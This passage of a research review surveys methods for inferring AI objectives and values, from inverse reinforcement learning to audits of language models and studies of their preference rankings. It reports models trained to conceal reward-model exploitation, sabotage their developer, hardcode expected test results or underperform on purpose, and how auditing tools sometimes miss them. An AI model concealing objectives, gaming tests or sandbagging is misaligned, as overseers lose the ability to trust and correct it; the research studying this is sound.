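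It isn't clear how accurate a model of behaviour has to be. Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, though better models reduced them. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that the result can be catastrophic if the observer is wrong about which options the agent had. For example, an agent that never presses the button may be unable to reach it.

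An observer could instead try to learn the pattern of mistakes from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned it separately from the rewards, but met serious practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same behaviour runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. The observer needs some cases where they already know what the agent wants, and for a trained system these may be hard to find outside an experiment.

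### Acting without knowing the reward

A learner can sometimes act well without settling on one reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's unknown reward function, even if it never recovers that function. This works if the reward is a weighted sum of things the observer can measure, such as a driver's speed and number of collisions. A learner that matches the expert's average on each of them will earn the same reward whatever the weights are. But the method needs the right list of things to measure, and it isn't designed to outperform the expert.

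When the best action depends on which reward function is correct, the observer can choose the action whose worst-case loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest. Suppose the observer must choose for the agent between the 90% button and the safe option worth 7, and assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 10. A press is worth between 1 and 9 to the agent, so the agent could lose as much as 6 by pressing but at most 2 by taking the safe option. The safe option is more cautious, but if the agent does want the prize, taking the safe option will be worth 2 less to it than pressing every time.

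Caution gives much less protection if the observer won't exclude any reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), who proved that for any policy, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would. Suppose two options could each be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to choose an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which loses 2. Tossing a coin in that case would lose 1 on average, and no other way of choosing can guarantee a smaller average loss.

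To do better, the observer has to rule out some reward functions, either by testing the agent in other environments or by assuming something about what it wants or how it errs. But someone could choose the safe option for the agent every day without learning what it values, including whether it cares about the prize.

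## Tests on systems whose trained objective is known

Someone who infers a reward function from an unfamiliar system's behaviour usually has no way to check the answer. Researchers can create cases where they can check it by training a system on a reward they chose, trying to infer that reward without using their knowledge of it, and comparing the inferred reward with the chosen one.

The researchers in these tests know what they rewarded, but a system may learn to pursue something else, as the CoinRun players did. If a method correctly found that those players headed for the end of the level, a test that took the coin as the right answer would count that finding as an error.

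### Fitting a reward to a model's answers

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward came from a classifier they had trained to recognise toxic comments. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to try to recover that reward from the models' answers.

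Like Ng and Russell's rule, their method chooses a reward function that scores the observed behaviour well above the alternatives. It pairs a non-toxic answer from the trained model with a toxic answer to the same prompt from the model before that training. A language model represents each answer as a list of numbers, h, and the inferred reward is w·h + b, a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The method adjusts w and b to make the non-toxic answers score higher, with an extra penalty whenever the toxic answer in a pair scores higher instead.

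The inferred rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the models with these rewards. The smaller model's chance of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. They measure agreement with the labels on the sentences, not with the original classifier. A perfect copy of the classifier would have matched its accuracy, but the inferred rewards scored slightly higher. The method also received answers already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, which strongly hinted at the purpose of the training. The original training hardly changed the larger model, lowering its chance of producing toxic text only from 23.7% to 22.2%. The inferred reward seems to reflect what counts as toxic more accurately than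 how much the model avoided toxicity.

When the original training went badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such results to detect bad training, but an observer who didn't already know that the training had failed could equally blame the method. They also encountered partial identifiability in practice. Their 60 rounds of fitting each produced a reward function, and eight of these did similarly well, although some mainly punished toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. They consider this an advantage because a developer can choose whichever suits the next model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the present model values.

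### Comparing a model before and after training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, describe a method that doesn't need sorted answers. It uses only what a model writes before and after training from human feedback. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the earlier version, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network gives each answer a score R, and picks answer i with probability

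e^(R_i) / (e^(R_0) + e^(R_1) + e^(R_2) + e^(R_3) + e^(R_4))

If the trained model's answer scores 3 and the other four score 1 each, the network picks that answer about 65% of the time. If all five score the same, it picks that answer 20% of the time.

These scores can stand in for the reward because a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version during training. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. So if training raised the probability of one answer relative to another by a factor of 20, the first answer's reward should be higher by about 3, the natural logarithm of 20, in suitable units.

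Beigi and colleagues tested this with five existing reward models, training a language model on each. The inferred and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean they ranked all answers in the same order. In 84% to 88% of pairs of answers, both rewards scored the same answer higher. GPT-4 then judged answers from a new model trained on the inferred reward against the original model's, and preferred the new model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

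Preference optimisation copied the original model slightly better, although it produces no separate reward function. A close match in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the objective behind that behaviour. Comparing the model before and after training can also reveal only what training changed. If both versions refuse to help with a burglary 99% of the time, the inferred reward will not favour refusing.

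Beigi and colleagues look for reward hacking by applying a sparse autoencoder to the network that gives the scores. The autoencoder is a second network that redescribes the scoring network's internal activity as a sum of a few features, which people can often interpret. Each feature raises or lowers the score. Using a few hundred answers known to be hacks, they flag any feature whose average contribution to the scores of those answers is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, a feature that normally adds 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds an average of 0.7 to the scores of the hacked answers is three standard deviations above normal.

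When the reward favoured long answers, the method flagged 22 features, including some for repeating a point and some for adding needless caveats. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged features gave a hacked answer a higher score than an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time. But the method needs examples of hacking that somebody has already recognised, so it is of limited use against kinds that nobody has thought of.

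### Putting the objectives into words

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to find objectives that nobody has listed in advance. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses versions of a model saved at intervals during training and the reward scores for their answers. A second language model reads how the answers to each prompt changed from one version to the next and proposes descriptions of the trend, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Obj-Disco selects the description that explains the largest share of the reward still unexplained, and keeps it if several other language models apply it consistently and the trend follows a regular curve. It then searches again, using the prompts where the descriptions kept so far explain the reward worst.

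Chen and colleagues trained new models on the resulting lists and measured how much of the true reward they earned, as a share of what the original model earned. The share was above 90% in every setting, including those where the true reward was a sum of three objectives they had written themselves. But this kind of score can overstate how well a method works. If the original model earns 5 and the new one earns 4.6, the share is 92%. If the model earned 4.5 before any training, though, the list has reproduced only a fifth of the improvement.

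Results were more modest with human judges, who saw an answer from an original model and picked the most similar of four other answers. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 36% of the time, the best rival method's model 27% of the time and the untrained model 21% of the time. In another study, people saw examples that Obj-Disco had selected to illustrate an objective, and 40% of the time they picked the right objective from four options.

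Chen and colleagues also studied a publicly available reward model for helpfulness that turned out to encourage answers about illegal or unethical acts. Obj-Disco listed a misaligned objective in 59% of 34 trials. Using a hand-written list of 15 possible objectives revealed one in 44%, and asking a language model to describe the changes never did. The intermediate versions seem to have helped, since Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in three of four trials with them and in one of four with only the first and last. Because nobody had planted this tendency, the case is more realistic than most, but there was also no known right answer. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model decide which objectives counted as misaligned.

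### Searching for a hidden objective

All three methods start from models that do not try to hide anything. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams finding it by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active in the model. Marks and colleagues also developed a way to make a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may bring out things it has learned not to say as an assistant.

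A team can't repeat a search once it knows the answer, so later researchers have mostly used AI agents instead. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

AuditBench is a larger test of the same kind, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

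Averaged across models, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool has a second language model write many fragments of text for the model under test to continue. With it, the investigator succeeded up to 87% of the time on models trained on documents. But on models trained on conversations and with the stronger of the two methods for preventing confession, no tool improved on chatting by more than about two percentage points.

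Investigators can also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its programs. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator usually kept asking general questions about puzzles. When another tool altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

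Newer tools have done better on some of these models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a different way of pushing a model towards honesty, which led to success in about 83% to 91% of runs, but only on the models trained on documents. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool had already reached 83% to 87% on those models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, though nobody has yet compared this with other methods.

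Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a small set of extra parameters that makes a model describe what it has learned. They train these parameters on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attach them to the model they want to examine. An investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but the advantage over the 58.0% in AuditBench's own results is only about one percentage point.

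They also tried the adapter on a copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had built. With the adapter, the model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but never its aim of getting high scores from reward models. This omission matters more than the missing biases for predicting the model's behaviour. Someone who knew the 16 biases could expect the model to show them again, but knowing the aim would also let them expect it to exploit a bias that nobody had trained it on, if it came across one.

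An auditor may not need such subtle methods for a model that doesn't conceal its objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to conceal it. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. Models that deliberately perform badly on tests are harder to catch, and ten methods failed to identify them reliably in an earlier audit. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, two such models described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33% of their answers, but other models also did so in 16% of theirs.

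### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

An auditor who finds a planted objective has shown that the method works on objectives planted in that way. Researchers usually plant one by training a finished model further on a narrow subject, which can leave unusually clear traces in the model's internal activity. An objective that arises during ordinary training may instead be mixed up with everything else the model learned at that stage.

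Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how easily a model's quirks can be found. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when discussing military topics. They trained in each quirk using seven methods, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often. Then they tried to find the quirks with four tools that examine a model's internal activity.

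The method used to plant a quirk strongly affected how easy it was to find. The most realistic method repeated the preference stage of an Olmo model's original training with the quirk mixed into the data. This often hid the quirk better than adding it through extra training afterwards. Quirks were usually far harder to find when a model had picked them up by imitating the answers of another model that already had them. No other ranking of the training methods held for all the quirks, tools and models.

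These results come from models with about a billion parameters, and even the realistic version was planted. They still mean that a success rate on planted objectives can't be used to estimate the success rate on a model whose objectives nobody planted. But they don't show that unplanned objectives are always harder to find, since a strong tendency may be obvious in ordinary use, as flattery was to the investigator in AuditBench.

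A better estimate is difficult to get. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which discusses a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations, points out that for hidden objectives, the only known right answer is the planted one. Auditors can sometimes confirm a discovery in a real model, as when Anthropic's agent found behaviours that researchers had already described in the company's Claude 4 models, but nobody can count the objectives that every method missed.

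### Decoding an agent's map and plans

Another approach is to look for signs of a goal in a system's internal activity and check them against its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The goal is known from the prompt rather than from training.

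The researchers first compared the model's moves with the shortest routes. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. To find out whether the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid, they trained a small network to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity. This network was right about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions.

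The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were correct on the decoded map, so the model may have been moving sensibly towards the goal's position on that map. But on an open grid two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so a move could easily be correct on a wrong map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, with about 87% correct.

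Arghal and colleagues could also read some of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, they could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. They could predict its next five moves correctly at most about 7% of the time.

These results don't establish that the model used the decoded map to choose its moves. Its moves did not change when the researchers altered its internal activity at a single layer, in the places where they had read the map. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. The researchers also knew which square was the goal and trained their network to find it, so the same procedure would be much harder to use on a system whose goal nobody knew.

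In some grids, a door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key to open it, which it did every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who had seen only grids without keys would have identified the model's goal correctly but had no warning that it would also collect useless keys.

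## Preferences drawn from a model's choices, and whether they guide its conduct

Arghal and colleagues could judge GPT-OSS-20B's moves because the prompt told the model where to go. To learn what a model favours without a given goal, researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes thousands of times and look for a pattern. Large models' answers fit a single ranking surprisingly well. It is less clear whether that ranking affects what a model does when it isn't asked to choose.

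### From choices to a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, swapping the order of the outcomes to cancel out any habit of picking the first. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a sample, concentrating on pairs where the preference seemed close.

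Models don't always give the same answer twice. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for this with a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome (how much it is worth to the chooser) as varying from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². On each occasion, the chooser picks whichever outcome happens to be worth more. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

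where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference between them has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If each variance were 2, the probability would be Φ(0.5), or about 69%. Fitting works in the other direction, by adjusting the means and variances of all the outcomes until the predictions match the choices as closely as possible.

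The size of a fitted difference depends on the assumed pattern of noise. An observer who assumed the model was a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 would infer a difference of about 1.67 from the same 84%. The order of the two outcomes would stay the same, but claims about how much more one is worth than the other need more caution.

The best-known result from this method comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. For example, if a is 1 for two countries, and b is 0 for the first and −2.3 for the second, ten lives in the second country are worth ln 10 − 2.3, or about 0, the same as one life in the first. GPT-4o never made such a trade, and may deny having any such preference if asked directly.

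### The case for calling the ranking a value system

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, with the first preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of sets. Rankings fitted to a model's choices also predicted its new choices better as models became more capable. If a model had only picked up unrelated opinions from its training text, there would be little reason to expect its answers about kayaks and carbon taxes to fit together.

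Mazeika and colleagues found other signs that the rankings were more than a list of opinions. Larger models tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its possible outcomes. They also seemed to value some things as means. Their utilities for the early steps in short invented stories, such as one about working hard for a promotion, roughly matched how likely each step was to lead to a good ending. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work made promotion less likely. A simple probe of a large model's internal activity could estimate an outcome's utility almost as accurately as the fitted ranking did. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or put a long programming task before them.

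The evidence closest to conduct comes from questions that the model doesn't answer with A or B. One question was which painting it would save if a particular museum were on fire. The largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. So the ranking carries over to a different way of asking, which is impressive given that it was based on single-letter answers. But the model is still only answering a question about its preferences.

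Such choices are also easy to describe in terms of utility. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that must answer with a single token already follows a standard economic model of choice exactly. The network gives each label a score and picks it with a probability proportional to e^score, so we can call the scores utilities. This works for any single question, much as a constant reward fits any behaviour, so the ranking is informative only if an option keeps its utility when the question around it changes. In that study, several models were coherent about economic content and rarely produced preference cycles, but this did not mean that they ignored economically irrelevant features of the question.

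One such feature is the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, because treating these answers as a 50–50 split made the rankings fit much better. But the fit would probably also improve if the habit were an ordinary bias, since averaging over both orders would cancel it out. Either way, a forced choice hides how often a model has no preference.

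### Offering the preferred outcome as a prize

People who want something will usually work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and four kinds of outcome: saving people of a given religion, saving people of a given nationality, saving animals of a given species, and enacting a political policy. They fitted a separate ranking for each model and kind of outcome. These 28 rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% at worst. Within any one religion, nationality or species, the models almost always preferred to save more people or animals.

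The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the researchers used the same prompt twice, once with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models, which could not see the outcomes, judged which piece was better.

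If the rankings worked like desires, the pieces written for a highly ranked prize should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2%. Zhou and Ackerman used the same judging procedure to test several other changes to the prompt:

| What the researchers compared | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
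| High-ranked prize against care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Added plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort is the most important control. The model was told that the competition mattered and that it had to perform well, and this improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. So the models could write better than they normally did, and the judges could detect the improvement. The plea also made the essays about 17 words longer on average, while a high-ranked prize added 0.3 words.

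The prizes seem to have differed enough to matter. The average gap in fitted utility was 2.18, and if each outcome had a variance of 0.5, as in the example above, a gap of that size would lead a model to choose the better outcome more than 98% of the time. Larger gaps also did not reliably produce more wins. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rate did not rise steadily up to that point.

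Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether even the low-ranked prizes had already pushed the models to their limit. The models still had room to improve, since high-ranked prizes did no better than the hospital prompt, and adding a plea to that prompt improved the work considerably. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. On a set of programming problems, whose answers a program can check, the models solved 57.7% with a high-ranked prize, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none.

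The harmful prizes complicate the result. Even with outright refusals removed, models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful than when there was no prize, so they evidently did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes the researchers chose, so the poor work may be a partial refusal rather than the result of weighing one outcome against another.

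### What the result on writing leaves open

The interval rules out a large effect but not an advantage of three percentage points. The judges also called more than half of the pairs ties, which the win rates exclude.

A model may not believe that its essay will save a thousand people. This would explain why the prize had no effect, but the questions used to fit the ranking are just as hypothetical, so the ranking would show only what a model says about imaginary cases. Neither experiment would then show what the model would do if it took the stakes seriously.

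Another possibility is that models have preferences but do not let them affect the quality of their work. We expect a surgeon to operate equally carefully on patients she likes and patients she doesn't. Ruth may prefer one charity to another, but she might not test a sample any more carefully if her employer promised to donate to the one she prefers. The comparison is imperfect, because the surgeon is supposed to be doing her best already, while the models wrote better when someone asked them to. Still, developers train models to follow instructions, and a plea for effort is more like an instruction than a prize is.

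Preferences may also influence some kinds of conduct but not others. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. If that is right, a model's ranking might predict which charity it will recommend but not how hard it will work for that charity. A biased recommendation can do harm even if the model makes no special effort, so the writing experiment does not show that objectionable rankings are harmless. Zhou and Ackerman say only that such preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern", and they did not test the most capable models.

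### Values professed and values acted on

Other researchers start from broad values such as security or honesty, and compare what a model says about them with what it chooses in a particular situation. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a psychological questionnaire that scores ten values, including power, tradition and benevolence, by asking how closely 40 short descriptions match the person answering. The models also read 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and chose among four possible actions, each meant to express a different value. The correlation between the questionnaire scores and the choices was only 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 Americans who did both tasks.

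With only ten values, the two correlations are too close to tell apart, so these figures don't show that models are less consistent than people. The low correlation may also be partly due to the options offered. In one example, a mother is upset that her former partner will take their three-year-old to meet his new girlfriend, who is having a bouncy castle. The mother could insist on being consulted in future, suggest a meeting to go over what they had agreed, concentrate on how much the boy will enjoy himself, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Most people would probably suggest the meeting, whatever they value most. This might explain why the ten models chose almost identically and matched the average human choices almost perfectly.

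A model can rate every value highly on the questionnaire, but each request for advice forces it to favour one. The questionnaire scores were also less stable, varying by about 9.3% when Huang and colleagues reworded the instructions, compared with 2.5% for the choices. A weak match between the two measures therefore does not necessarily show that a model fails to act on its values.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) let the models reply in their own words. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, a model first said whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of the same ten values. It then advised the person facing the dilemma, either immediately or after writing out four steps of reasoning. Another language model labelled the values in the advice. A score of 1 means these labels perfectly matched the model's first answers, and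 random labels score about 0.30. GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it replied immediately and 0.42 when it reasoned first. Two smaller models also did slightly worse after reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better.

Reasoning, then, doesn't reliably bring advice closer to professed values. But part of the measured gap comes from asking about ten values and then reading a short reply. Rakshit and colleagues also calculate a distance

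D = (1/20) × the sum over the ten values of |v − a|

where v is the professed stance and a is the stance in the advice, each scored as 1 for encouraging, 0 for neutral and −1 for discouraging. A value that the advice never mentions counts as 0. Suppose a model says that six values should be encouraged, and its advice encourages three of them and doesn't mention the others. The advice contradicts nothing the model said, but D is 3/20 = 0.15. GPT-4o's actual average was about 0.17 without reasoning and 0.18 with it, so omissions like these could account for most of the distance.

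The models often mentioned power, achievement or excitement while reasoning but left them out of their advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to favour socially acceptable replies. A human adviser deliberating in the ordinary way might also consider someone's chances of promotion, decide that their safety matters more, and talk only about safety. To show that the reasoning was a pretence, one would need cases where the advice contradicts the conclusion the models reached while reasoning.

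### How much the answer format matters

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, changed only the answers that models could give. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then to choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflicted. The models had to pick a side in some versions, but could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in others.

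When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions improved the match substantially. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to about zero or below.

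A made-up case shows how the first change could work. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of values. It has a firm preference in 40 and follows it in the dilemmas. It has no preference in the other 60, so if it has to choose, it does so effectively at random. Its stated preferences and its choices in the dilemmas will then agree on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs on average, and it will seem inconsistent on the other 30. If it can say that it has no preference, only the 40 firm preferences will remain, and the two sets of answers will agree on all of them, even though the model's values haven't changed.

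The second change has a different explanation. At least 48% of every model's answers to the abstract questions were neutral, as were almost all of some models' answers to the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings, so the final correlations depend on the few decisive ones. A correlation near zero could mean that a model acts against its professed values, or just that it rarely took a side. "Depends" may even be the best answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy.

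A single figure for the gap between the values a model states and those it acts on is hard to interpret without knowing what other answers the model could have given. The same applies to the fitted rankings of outcomes, since Mazeika and colleagues required the model to answer A or B every time. But the answer format can't explain everything. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of values into its instructions, its choices in the dilemmas did not reliably move closer to that ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further away.

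The preferences a model shows also depend on the type of situation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares one-off questions about dividing benefits with games in which the result also depends on another player. The models seemed to care more about their partner's payoff and the environment in the questions than in the games. They showed almost no concern for equality in either. People who seem generous in such one-off decisions tend to be generous in games too, but the paper's results suggest one can't assume this of language models.

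### Reading the balance between two aims

A ranking gives each outcome a single position, but a choice can also show how someone balances aims that conflict. A friend who has baked a terrible cake asks what you think of it, and you want to be both honest and kind. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, analyse choices like this with a model of polite speech that psychologists had already fitted to people. It assumes that a speaker chooses a remark by adding up three utilities:

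total = ω_inf × informational + ω_soc × social + ω_pre × presentational

The informational utility measures how well the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion from the remark, and the social utility measures how favourable an opinion the listener will infer. The presentational utility is higher when the remark makes clear what balance the speaker wants to appear to strike between honesty and kindness. The ω's are the weights to be estimated. As with a Boltzmann agent, the probability of each remark is proportional to e^(α × total), where α measures how reliably the speaker picks the remark with the highest total.

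A simplified case with only the first two utilities shows how the choices reveal the weights. Suppose the cake deserves one star out of five. If you call it "terrible", the listener will be 80% sure that you mean one star, and will expect 1.2 stars on average. If you call it "not amazing", she will be 30% sure and will expect 2.2. The informational utility is the logarithm of the listener's confidence in the true rating, so it is −0.22 for "terrible" and −1.20 for "not amazing". The social utility is the rating she expects, so it is 1.2 for "terrible" and 2.2 for "not amazing". With α at 5, a speaker who puts 70% of the weight on informing will choose "terrible" about 87% of the time, and one who puts 30% on it will do so about 12% of the time. An observer who sees how often the speaker says "terrible" can therefore infer the weights.

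Murthy and colleagues gave language models stories about cakes, poems and presentations, told them the speaker's real opinion, and offered eight remarks to choose from. They separately asked the models what opinion each remark would fit. The second task helps to distinguish a model's preferences from its misreadings of the remarks, because a model might choose "not amazing" to be kind, or because it takes the phrase to mean "terrible".

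The versions of commercial models that reason before answering gave more weight to being informative than to being kind. Instructions to favour one aim shifted the models' weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions shifted people's. In a second set of tests, on smaller models trained in eight ways, the choice of starting model seemed to affect the weights more than the feedback data or the training method did. This is a further reason not to infer a system's values directly from its training signal.

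The method's main advantage is that its numbers have a definite meaning. A heavy weight on kindness in the cake stories predicts what a model will say about a bad poem, and may be a sign of flattery elsewhere. But researchers must choose beforehand which aims to include. If a model chooses "not amazing" because reviewers often write it, the fit will still represent that habit as some mixture of honesty and kindness. The fitted weights predicted new answers with about half the error of randomly chosen weights, a fairly easy test to pass. The answers were also multiple choice, and in some versions the model was predicting what another person would say.

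### Whether a coherent ranking is enough

Mazeika and colleagues think a model has a value system in a meaningful sense if its preferences are coherent enough for a utility function to describe them, and that this is already true of large models. Zhou and Ackerman think these preference rankings are not desires, because they don't motivate anything. The disagreement is partly about the word "value". If a value is a lasting tendency to favour some results over others, a ranking that appears only in answers to questions about preferences is a borderline case, because answering "B" doesn't bring about any of the results being ranked.

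Schroeder's theory allows for desires that no action could serve, but this has little bearing on the writing competition, where the prompt told the models exactly how to bring about the outcome they preferred. The requirement that a value should move a system to act therefore seems right for predicting what the system will do. But effort is only one way of acting on a preference, and Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that preferences might affect behaviour in settings they did not test.

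Each side's tests suggest which results should change its mind. The claim that models have value systems would be in doubt if large models' rankings depended on wording or the order of options, or if they failed to predict answers in free text. Mazeika and colleagues also report that models follow their rankings more closely as they become more capable. If this extends to effort, the most capable models should write better for prizes they rank highly, and a null result there would count against their claim. Zhou and Ackerman looked for a reliable advantage for high-ranked prizes, preferably one that grew with the gap in utility, and they should accept such a result as evidence that the rankings motivate models.

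A fairer test would give models real alternatives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) has models choose between actual tasks instead of described states of the world, and also observes them as agents with more freedom to act. If a model kept picking the tasks it ranked highly, even when that meant giving up something else it ranked highly, it would be hard to describe it as merely answering questions.

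Another test is to change a model's ranking and see whether its conduct changes too. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. After the training, its free-text answers matched its own top-ranked option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before, so what it wrote still had some connection to the new ranking. Nobody has yet reported giving such a model the writing competition, or asking it for advice about donations, both before and after the change. If its advice changed with its ranking, even though the training included no advice, the ranking would seem to be part of what guides the model. If only its answers to forced choices changed, the training would have affected little beyond how it answers that kind of question.

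## Whether inferred values stay the same over time and across settings

Suppose an auditor asks a language model to choose between charitable causes, and the fitted ranking puts preventing malaria above restoring museums. If the auditor only wants to describe how this version answers, the ranking has to stay the same when someone repeats the questions. If a charity wants the model to advise its donors, the ranking also has to hold in conversations with them. If the model is to manage a budget for weeks, the preference has to last through a long task. If the charity still relies on the audit next year, the preference has to survive any further training in the meantime.

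Researchers have tested all four kinds of stability, mostly in separate studies. Models do best when someone simply repeats the question.

### Repeating the question

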